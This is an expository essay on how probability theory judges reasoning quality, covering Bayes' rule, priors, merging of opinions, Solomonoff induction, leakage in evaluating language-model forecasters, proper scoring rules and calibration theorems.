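# Whether a mind could reason better than humans from the same information, and how probability theory would judge it

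## The question, and the probability needed to state it

Probability theory gives us a way to judge whether one person has reasoned better than another from the same information. It treats belief as a matter of degree and has a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Philosophers who study that rule call their field Bayesian epistemology, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Psychologists use the same rule as a standard for human judgement. The question here is whether some mind could do better than humans by that standard, perhaps much better, from the same information.

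### One test result, two answers

Suppose a disease affects 1% of the people screened for it. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. Ada and Ben know these three figures, and both see that a patient has tested positive. When asked how likely the patient is to be ill, Ada says 90% and Ben says about 9%.

Ben is right. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) shows the calculation as a count of people, using the same figures for breast cancer and mammograms. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 990 do not. Of the 10 who have it, 9 test positive. Of the 990 who do not, 89 test positive. So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, have breast cancer.

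Ada's 90% is correct as the share of ill people who test positive, but the patient wants to know what share of people who test positive are ill. According to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, medical students and professionals often confuse the two and also fail to account for how rare the disease is, which raises their estimates. In one study cited by *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70–80%, when the right answer was 7.8%. Estimates varied more in later experiments. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, reports that physicians' estimates ranged from 1% to 90%, with the same result among 160 gynaecologists in 2007.

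Ben's estimate is more accurate across all 98 women who test positive. Ada expects about 88 of them to be ill and Ben expects about 9, and the actual number is 9. For a single patient, Ada's estimate is closer if that patient turns out to be ill. Now suppose a ticket pays $100 if a patient is ill. Ada is 90% sure, so she should be willing to pay up to $90 for it. If she buys one for each of the 98 women at that price, she spends $8,820 and collects $900. Ben pays a little over $9 a ticket and breaks even. He can't tell which 9 women are ill, and he used only information that Ada also had.

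### Bayes' rule in odds form

The number that Ada or Ben attaches to "this patient is ill" is a credence, a degree of belief given as a probability between 0 and 1. Betting prices are one rough way to give such numbers a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that a person who hates gambling may be very sure of something and still refuse to bet on it. The prior is the credence before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. For Ben, the evidence is the positive result, the prior is 1% and the posterior is about 9%.

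What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. An ill patient has a 90% chance of testing positive and a healthy one a 9% chance, so the ratio is 10. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 99. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 10/109, or about 9.2%.

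The head count shows why the rule holds. A positive result rules out the 902 women who tested negative. It does not favour any of the remaining 98 over the others, so the ratio of ill to healthy among them stays at 9 to 89. Bayesian updating only removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and keeps the rest in the same proportion.

Writing the rule in odds separates two things that Ada confused, a reasoner's starting odds and how much the evidence should change them. Likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. A ratio of 10 multiplies anyone's odds by ten, whatever they believed before, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A negative result on this test has a ratio of about one ninth, which lowers the 1% probability to about 0.1%.

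Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. If the patient has a second positive result, from a test whose mistakes have no connection with those of the original test, the odds become 100 to 99 and the probability about 50%. A third such result brings it to 91%. Ada's confidence would therefore suit a patient with three independent positives. (Repeating the same test on the same patient is usually worth less than this, since whatever fooled it once may well fool it again.)

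### Evidence, starting assumptions and working out

Two people can end up with different credences because they have different evidence, because they began from different assumptions, or because they worked out different things from the same evidence and assumptions. Any of these could explain Ada's 90%, but only the last would make Ben the better reasoner beyond dispute.

If Ada had also seen a biopsy report, 90% might be sensible, and her advantage over Ben would be extra information. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, describe a similar case. John and Mary look out of different windows at a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Each has reason to treat the other's opinion as evidence, because it sums up a view of the car that they did not have. Cowen and Hanson draw on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that Bayesian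 reasoners who would believe the same things given the same information cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them, even if their evidence differs.

Suppose instead that there was no biopsy, and that Ada trained in a specialist clinic where 47% of the patients sent for this test were ill. Bayes' rule does give 90% if she starts from 47%. Starting there would be a plain mistake in this example, because the question gives the rate as 1%. But most questions worth arguing about don't give a rate, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are allowed when none is given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two camps. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, meaning one whose credences obey the axioms of probability. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, spreading credence evenly over the possibilities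 unless there is a reason not to.

After seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black, a person with coherent priors may become more confident that the next will be black, stay equally confident, or even become less confident, depending on which priors they hold. None of these priors breaks a law of probability. So on the subjective view, a person could update correctly, be wrong about raven after raven, and have made no error of reasoning. A mind could also beat humans in case after case merely because its priors happened to suit the world, and it is far from obvious that this should count as reasoning better.

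The difficulty is smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, strong evidence tends to outweigh the prior. After three independent positive results, Ben's 1% has risen to 91% and the specialist's 47% to 99.9%, so their large initial disagreement has nearly disappeared. Second, people are unlikely to be born with their priors on particular topics. Cowen and Hanson observe that human DNA has far too few bits to encode detailed opinions on everything people can disagree about, so most of the content must come from the environment. If that is right, much of what looks like a starting assumption is old evidence whose source the person has forgotten, and we can ask whether they handled that evidence well.

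That leaves working out, which is where Ada went wrong. She made a blunder, but working out involves more than avoiding blunders. In 1915 Einstein checked his new theory of gravity against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. After some calculation he saw that general relativity implied the oddity and Newton's theory did not. He rightly became more confident in his theory without making any new observations. Bayes' rule has no natural place for this, because it describes a reasoner who immediately sees every logical consequence of every hypothesis and so would have had nothing left to calculate.

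Real reasoners have to calculate, and this alone can lead them to disagree. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers two agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about something only if they also disagree, at least as strongly, about an average error. That average is the same whatever the state of the world, so private information about the world has no bearing on it, and a lasting disagreement under those conditions is fundamentally about who computes badly.

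### What the example leaves open

The screening test shows that some people reason worse than others from the same information, which hardly anyone would deny. Such errors are also fairly easy to correct. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 final-year medical students a problem about a forest in which 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% probability of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% probability. The students had to work out how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. The answer is 50%, since 4% of all the mushrooms are red and poisonous and another 4% are poisonous and some other colour. Before any teaching, 36% of the students got it right. After an hour's class on turning percentages into counts, 64% did. On a similar problem stated in counts, 68% were right before the class and 89% after it. The students saw the same two problems both times and the study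 had no untrained comparison group, so familiarity may account for part of the improvement. Still, a gap that shrinks this much after an hour's teaching, or with a change of wording, is weak evidence for a difference between kinds of mind.

A more basic limitation of the puzzle is that no mind, however powerful, could improve on Ben's answer. Given only those three figures and a positive result, 9% is the best answer. The puzzle supplies every number and just two hypotheses, whereas a doctor with a patient who is hard to diagnose has to think of the possible diseases before weighing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a disorder nobody has yet listed may fit the symptoms better than any that is listed. Arithmetic about screening tests cannot show whether the best human answer in such cases falls far short of what the evidence would support or is already about as good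 as any answer could be.

The first of two harder questions is whether any mind could reason much better than the best humans from the same evidence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answers yes in *That Alien Message* (2008). He argues that even Einstein used his evidence very wastefully, and that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer no, at least for forecasting events such as elections. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that human performance at such forecasting is already close to the limit that chance imposes.

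The other question is whether such an advantage, if it existed, could be more than extra effort and time. The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks it could, because other minds may grasp things that ours cannot, just as an ape cannot understand quantum mechanics. The physicist David Deutsch, who describes Rees's view in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, disagrees. He thinks the human brain's hardware is limited only by speed and memory, and that people can add to both.

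## Holding the information fixed

Both harder questions assume that the two reasoners have the same information, which is difficult to arrange. Suppose two doctors read the same few hundred patient files and one gets more diagnoses right. She may reason better, but she may also have read more journals, trained in a hospital that saw many such patients, or started with a hunch that happened to fit these cases.

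One doctor's advantage over another counts as better reasoning only if three things match. The first is the case file, which is the easiest to control because anyone can give both doctors the same one. The second is background knowledge, which is everything else they have learned that bears on the case, such as what the drugs in the file do. The third is their priors, the credences they would have had before learning any of it.

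### Background knowledge

Two doctors from the same medical school have fairly similar backgrounds, but a doctor and a language model do not. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from far more writing than any person could read, including a good part of the medical literature. The doctor knows things that people seldom write down, such as how a patient looks an hour before collapsing. So even when the doctor and the model are given the same file, their total evidence is never the same.

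*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways in which a model that only imitates people could outdo them. Two of these mostly involve pooling information. The model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, and it can combine what two people know separately to answer a question that neither could. It can also give more consistent answers than people do and learn from their judgements what they know but cannot put into words.

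The remaining way for a model to beat people is to have better priors, which comes closest to reasoning better from the same records. Cunningham imagines a model that learns from a long list of astronomical observations and finds a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. In 2023, he knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way.

It is easier to establish the narrower claim that one reasoner gets more cases right than another when both have the same file but different background knowledge. That is enough for a patient to decide whom to consult. It also shows that the file supported better answers than the doctor gave, at least for someone with the right background knowledge. It doesn't show whether the doctor reasoned badly or lacked a fact.

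Experimenters can narrow the gap in background knowledge by choosing specialists as the human participants and letting them look things up. They can also invent cases, with made-up diseases and stated rates, so that outside knowledge hardly helps. But invented cases tend to resemble the screening puzzle, where a careful person already gives the best possible answer.

### Two priors and one coin

Matching the priors is harder still. Suppose Cleo and Dan watch ten tosses of a coin, and eight come up heads. Beforehand, Cleo thought the coin's long-run share of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while Dan was fairly sure it was close to a half. Statisticians write Cleo's prior as Beta(1, 1) and Dan's as Beta(50, 50). The two numbers work much like counts of heads and tails already seen. Updating adds the new heads to the first number and the new tails to the second. The credence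 that the next toss will be heads is then the first number divided by the sum of both.

So Cleo moves to Beta(9, 3) and a credence of 9/12, or 0.75. Dan moves to Beta(58, 52) and a credence of 58/110, or about 0.53. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Dan's answer is much closer to the truth if the coin is fair, and Cleo's is if it lands heads 80% of the time. Over a long series of coins, who looked like the better reasoner would depend on whether the coins were ordinary or bent.

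Dan's prior is also exactly what Cleo's would have become if she had watched 98 earlier tosses that split evenly. He may have started with the same prior as Cleo, seen those tosses years ago and forgotten them. Cowen and Hanson suspected that much of what people take for starting assumptions is forgotten evidence. Nobody could tell from Dan's answers whether his prior was a starting assumption or came from tosses he had forgotten. Two people with the same file and the same conscious knowledge may therefore still have different evidence.

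More tosses reduce the problem. After 800 heads in 1,000, Cleo's credence is about 0.80 and Dan's about 0.77. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind for two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of observations. The two must start with priors for which, as *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) puts it, "they agree on what events are possible". More exactly, any event that has probability zero for one of them must have probability zero for the other. Each then assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero.

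The condition matters, as an example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time, no run of tosses will change either person's mind.

Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts with a credence of 11% in heads and an optimist who starts with 89%, both watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their credences for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their credences that the long-run share of heads exceeds a threshold near 64% still differ by 23 points. If people can disagree this much after 600 tosses of one coin, there is little reason to expect that evidence has removed the influence of their priors on a question such as whether a new treaty will hold.

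*Convergence of opinions* (2023) turns the theorem into a kind of test. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, a gambler who bets against their forecasts can discredit at least one forecaster, though the result does not identify in advance which.

### Whether evidence supports just one credence

Philosophers disagree about whether at least one of Cleo and Dan must have had the wrong prior. Roger White argued in 2005 that a given body of total evidence allows only one rational attitude to any proposition, a view known as uniqueness. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes allows several.

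In his best-known argument, White supposes that the evidence permits you either to believe something or to disbelieve it. He says you might then as well take a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random, because weighing the evidence would bring you no closer to the truth.

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) answers that people weigh evidence by standards they expect to lead them to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are the priors. Someone who trusts her standards has no reason to regard her conclusion as a coin flip, even if she accepts that another person could rationally use different ones. *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (Simpson, 2017) argues that this does not remove the arbitrariness. It seems fair to ask why she trusts her own standards and not her neighbour's.

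The everyday case for permissivism is that sensible experts disagree. Palaeontologists have long argued about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd if everyone on one side were irrational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, so such experts may be responding to different evidence. Schoenfield doubts that this explains enough, because most of the relevant evidence is in books and papers that all the experts can read. If tiny differences in life experience counted as relevant evidence, she says, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have more relevant evidence than a palaeontologist.

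She also objects to the precision that uniqueness requires. Your evidence would have to support one exact credence in the claim that more than 300 elephants exist. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would determine such numbers, but neither he nor anyone else has succeeded.

Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, reply to the pill argument with a story about ten people in a room who have the same evidence but each reason about it in a different way. On every question, nine of them agree and are right, while the tenth reaches the opposite conclusion. Nobody can predict who the tenth will be, but over time it is each person equally often, so each is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec hold that all ten may rationally believe what their own reasoning supports, even though on every question one of them disagrees with the rest. Weighing the evidence is still worthwhile,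 since a random pill would be right only half the time.

In their story, someone who could reason in all ten ways and side with the majority would be right every time, without any evidence the others lacked. So even if several responses to the same evidence are rational, another way of handling it can be more accurate than any of them.

The two views differ on what makes one reasoner better than another. If uniqueness is true and two people with the same total evidence have different credences, at least one of them has a credence the evidence doesn't support, and the better reasoner is the one who comes closer to the credence it does support. But without a general method for working out that credence, someone who accepts uniqueness still has to judge people largely by their results.

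For a permissivist, the difference alone doesn't show that either reasoner is better. One is better if the other has broken a rule that binds everyone, such as the rule for updating, or if her own standards lead to the truth more reliably. But reliability can't be all that matters. In a sense, there is a prior that gives credence 1 to everything true and 0 to everything false, and someone who had it by luck would never be wrong. Titelbaum and Kopec point this out but dismiss that prior as irrelevant to whether the rest of us are rational.

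*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends the view that it is an objective matter whether evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and this places no substantive limit on anyone's prior. Whatever their priors, Cleo and Dan must both accept that eight heads in ten tosses have a likelihood ratio of about 6.9 in favour of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time over a fair one. So a comparison of reasoners is more informative if it includes how strongly each thinks the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, as well as what they finally believe.

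### What two people learn from each other's opinions

Cleo and Dan had different priors and saw the same tosses. Aumann's theorem, which Cowen and Hanson drew on, instead covers two people who start from the same prior and then learn different things. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end (Aumann 1976, *Agreeing to Disagree*).

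A small example shows how this can happen. One of four people, Amy, Bob, Cal or Dee, has taken a book, and each is equally likely to be the thief. Only Amy and Dee are left-handed. Ruth has found out only whether the thief is in the pair Amy and Bob or the pair Cal and Dee. Sam has found out only whether the thief is Dee. Each knows which question the other has answered, but not the answer, and both want to know how likely the thief is to be left-handed. In fact, Amy took the book.

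Ruth knows that it was Amy or Bob, so she says one half. This doesn't help Sam, because she would have said the same about Cal and Dee. He knows only that it was not Dee, which leaves Amy, Bob and Cal, so he says one third. From this Ruth can tell that Dee is innocent. If her pair had been Cal and Dee, she would now know it was Cal, who is right-handed, and would say zero. She says one half again, so Sam can rule out Cal. He moves to one half too, and they now agree after sharing only their answers.

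Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the short statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman shows that a natural weakening of any one of these assumptions lets people go on disagreeing openly. This can happen even if they share a prior, update correctly and satisfy the other conditions, as long as this is not common knowledge between them.

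So if a person and a machine explained their credences to each other at length and still disagreed, neither would necessarily have reasoned badly. Their priors might differ, or one might reasonably doubt how the other updates. The theorem also matters in practice when comparing reasoners, because one who sees a rival's forecast has more evidence than one who does not. Sam, for example, improved his answer by listening to Ruth.

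### No prior suits every world

If so much depends on priors, it would help to have one that everybody ought to use. Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate in 1964. Roughly, it treats every computer program that makes predictions as a hypothesis and gives the shorter programs more weight: a program of *n* bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The prior probability of any sequence of observations is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the programs give it:

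ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Here each μ is a hypothesis and each w is its weight. From then on the reasoner simply updates by Bayes' rule.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that such a mixture is attractive because it can lose only a limited amount in total before it catches up with a program that describes the world correctly. Every term in the sum is positive, so ξ(x) can never be smaller than any single term. If the correct program is 20 bits long, the mixture gives what actually happens at least about a millionth of the probability the program gives it, however long the sequence gets.

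No real reasoner could use the full mixture, because no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, we can construct a sequence by always choosing, of the two possible next results, the one the method considers less likely. A computer could generate this sequence, so another program could predict it perfectly, but the method never learns to predict it. Any reasoner that someone could build can therefore be beaten by another on some sequence.

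Solomonoff's prior is also not unique, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes "natural" languages, in which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, and "gruesome" languages, in which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, a reasoner using a natural language expects another zero, and one using a gruesome language may not. Defenders reply that the difference disappears with enough data, much as Cleo's and Dan's did. But the data so far fit both expectations equally well, so we cannot tell from them which language was right to start with. Titelbaum argues against uniqueness on similar grounds.

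The computer scientist David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems give this difficulty its most general form. In the example of the ten tosses, if every possible sequence of eleven results is equally likely, exactly half of the sequences that begin with the observed ten end in heads. So a person who expects the past to continue will guess the next toss correctly half the time, and so will a person who always expects the opposite.

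Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who each test several methods on data they have held back. One adopts the method that does best, and the other adopts the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the methods they choose do equally well on new cases.

Critics reject the averaging. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence of Solomonoff's approach, calls the assumption behind it absurd for any real situation, since the world plainly has structure. Carnap had similarly objected to treating all sequences as equally likely, because experience would then never teach anyone anything, which contradicts the basic principle of inductive reasoning.

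Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe all problems are equally likely, but he argues that denying it does not favour any particular method. To justify a method, you have to describe which problems are more likely and show that the method suits them. He accepts that hardly any scientist would choose the method that tested worst. Scientists evidently share an assumption about the world that makes testing worthwhile, though he thinks nobody has written it down.

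This makes "better" depend on the kinds of world one expects. No mind could out-predict humans in every conceivable world, because for every world where its habits of reasoning work well, there is another where they work badly. But humans and any rival would be answering questions about the same world. If one of them does better on a fair sample of those questions, it has a real advantage, though that advantage may not extend to questions unlike those in the sample.

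### Checking a comparison

Two reasoners can't have exactly the same information, but some differences can be avoided. The simplest precaution is to give both the same file and either let neither look anything up or give both the same library. Explanations that mention facts not in the file may reveal a breach. A stronger check is to test a reasoner with only the question. If it does almost as well without the file, most of its accuracy came from somewhere else.

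Questions about past events also need a date cut-off. Researchers often backtest language models, meaning they ask about past events as if they were still in the future. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes the cut-off for information the forecaster may use from the training cut-off, the later date when the model's training data end. If the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, a model with training data from 2024 may remember the answer. A sign of this is that the model's error jumps for questions settled after its training cut-off. But the later questions could simply be harder, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty, for example by using the forecasts a crowd made at the time.

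People remember outcomes too, so human forecasts for such a test should date from before the event. Asking people and the model about future events avoids this problem, but if the model's training ended months ago and it cannot search for news, the people will have more recent information.

Web search can also give a model later information, even when the search is limited to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports a search for "jan 6" that was limited to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is connected to that date only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a study of whether company mergers go through, notes that publishers keep editing old pages, so a page with an early date may contain later news. The study uses only models whose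 knowledge ends before its test period begins on 31 January 2025. It also warns that a model may find human forecasts in its search results and copy them, which would make it appear nearly as good as the humans.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) measures such leaks in two ways. It breaks a model's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and estimates how much each contributed to the forecast. It also measures how much accuracy falls when later information is strictly excluded, and treats the drop as a sign of how much of the original accuracy came from leaks. The second measure is probably safer, since an explanation may leave out what actually decided the forecast.

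The choice of questions can reveal the outcome even when neither the file nor the model contains later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down in 2024. Journalists then write less about it, so someone who later writes test questions from the news is unlikely to ask about the company's 2025 results. A forecaster who sees such a question, and knows it was written in hindsight, can infer that the company probably survived. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers.

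## Scoring accuracy and calibration

When two reasoners answer the same questions from the same file, their answers have to be scored over many cases, because one patient could not settle whether Ada or Ben was right. In 1950 the statistician Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits him as the first to take up this problem.

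### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the screening example, 98 women tested positive and 9 of them were ill. Ada's estimate of 90% scores 0.01 for each ill woman and 0.81 for each healthy one, which averages about 0.74. Ben's estimate of 9% averages about 0.083.

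The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Lower scores are again better. On the same 98 women, Ada averages 2.10 and Ben 0.31.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that stating your true credence gives you a better expected score than stating anything else. Suppose your credence is *q* and you state *p*. Your expected Brier score is

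q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nothing you say changes the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p = q. Your expected logarithmic score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope as *p* changes is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the lowest point is at p = q. The same algebra holds if *q* is the frequency with which such events really happen. So these rules favour accuracy as well as honesty.

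Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose 98 out of 100 events happen, and one forecaster says 99.99% every time while another says 90%. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score (0.020 versus 0.026), but the more cautious one has the better logarithmic score (0.15 versus 0.18).

The logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence that proves wrong far more heavily than the Brier score does, so it is the better choice when small probabilities matter. For an engineer, a 1% chance of a dam failing is very different from a 0.01% chance. If the dam does fail, the two forecasts get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

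The logarithmic score also fits with Bayes' rule. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that ranking people by their total logarithmic score on independent events is the same as ranking them by the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes. If each person is treated as a hypothesis about the world, the difference between two people's totals is therefore the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

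The drawback of the logarithmic score is that its penalty has no upper limit. Someone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, however good the rest of their record. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions this criticism, along with the score's sensitivity to small changes in a forecast. The Brier score is safer for ordinary questions, where one careless answer should not decide the result. Of two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

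The choice of proper scoring rule probably matters only when the forecasters being compared are close in accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper rule as the reward for each copy. On 965 new questions, the Brier score was 0.1648 for the copy trained with that rule and 0.1653 for the copy trained with the logarithmic score. The second copy did slightly better on the logarithmic score. Small differences like these were unstable when the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points. The untrained model did worse than both copies under either rule, with a Brier score of 0.1861.

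### What the score is made of

A Brier score of 0.16 does not show why a forecaster fell short of perfection. The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them for forecasts of rain, put all the days with the same forecast into one group and find how often it rained in each group. The base rate is how often it rained overall. Then, averaging over all the days:

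calibration error = average of (forecast − group's frequency of rain)²

resolution = average of (group's frequency of rain − base rate)²

uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B has a barometer and says 80% on 50 days, 40 of which are wet, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which are wet. Forecaster C reads the same barometer but says 90% whenever B says 80%, and 10% whenever B says 20%.

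| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because A gave a 50% chance of rain every day and it rained on half the days. But identical forecasts don't help a farmer decide which day to cut hay. C's forecasts are far more useful to the farmer, although they are less well calibrated than A's.

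C's calibration error is also easy to correct. Anyone with a record of C's forecasts and their outcomes can read C's 90% as 80% and C's 10% as 20%, which gives exactly B's forecasts, without knowing anything more about the weather. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that Murphy's terms measure the effects of this kind of relabelling. The calibration error is how much relabelling improves C's score (0.17 − 0.16), and the resolution is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than always stating the base rate (0.25 − 0.16).

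Relabelling doesn't help A, who gives every day the same probability. Zhu and Ebert write in their guidance on checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle, but it cannot improve resolution. Someone who read the barometer backwards and said 20% whenever B said 80% would have a terrible Brier score of 0.52 but the same resolution as B, because they would have sorted the days equally well and only put the wrong probabilities on them.

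The repair can even be made during the season. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) replace each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather.

This analysis doesn't depend on squaring the errors. Bröcker (2008) shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score divides into the same three parts. On the logarithmic score, A gets 0.69, B 0.50 and C 0.54, and the gap between B and C is again all calibration error.

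The same is true of the gap between Ada and Ben. Each gives a single number to all the women who test positive, so neither has any resolution among them, and Ada's extra 0.65 is entirely calibration error. A clinic that tracked its patients' outcomes could correct her number by replacing it with the observed rate.

### Why calibration cannot define better thinking

A's record already suggests that being calibrated takes little knowledge. Two mathematical results go further.

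Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the next day whether it rained, and updates by Bayes' rule. He proves that if her credences are coherent, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, her forecast is the expected outcome given all she knows. She therefore expects her error on any day to average zero whatever her earlier errors were, and such errors cancel out over a long series. The argument covers any infinite series of days, provided each is chosen before its outcome is known, including all the days on which she says 30%.

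But a coherent forecaster who expects to be calibrated may be wrong. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a reply printed with Dawid's paper, points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. That person is also certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong about the weather within days.

Dawid himself found the result troubling. Suppose the temperature has been above the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days for years. If she is coherent, she has to put this down to chance and still think tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to fall on either side of her estimate. An outsider can relabel C's forecasts without being incoherent, but C can't. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own credences like a statistical system, using them while they work and replacing them when they clearly don't, even though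 replacing them is incoherent.

He adds, however, that if the forecaster's prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in a set that includes the truth, ordinary updating will make her calibrated under fairly mild conditions. Lasting miscalibration is therefore a sign that she never considered the right hypothesis.

A forecaster cannot guarantee good calibration by choosing a better prior. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that for every prior there is a possible climate in which her forecasts would be miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days when she says the chance is 30%.

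*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can get as close to perfect calibration as she likes in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days. She needs no knowledge of the weather beyond the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Without randomness, she could face a sequence on which her forecasts are always wrong, like those Putnam constructed to defeat computable methods.

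Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and round it to, say, the nearest 1%, which keeps her calibration error very small. By the minimax theorem, a player in a game like this who may randomise can guarantee as good an average result without seeing the opponent's strategy as she could after seeing it. So the forecaster can keep her calibration error small even if Nature reveals nothing.

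A stricter test might require calibration on odd and even days separately, which would expose someone who says 50% every day in a place where wet and dry days alternate. But the same paper describes later proofs that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved more broadly that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would nearly always pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can nearly always pass it too.

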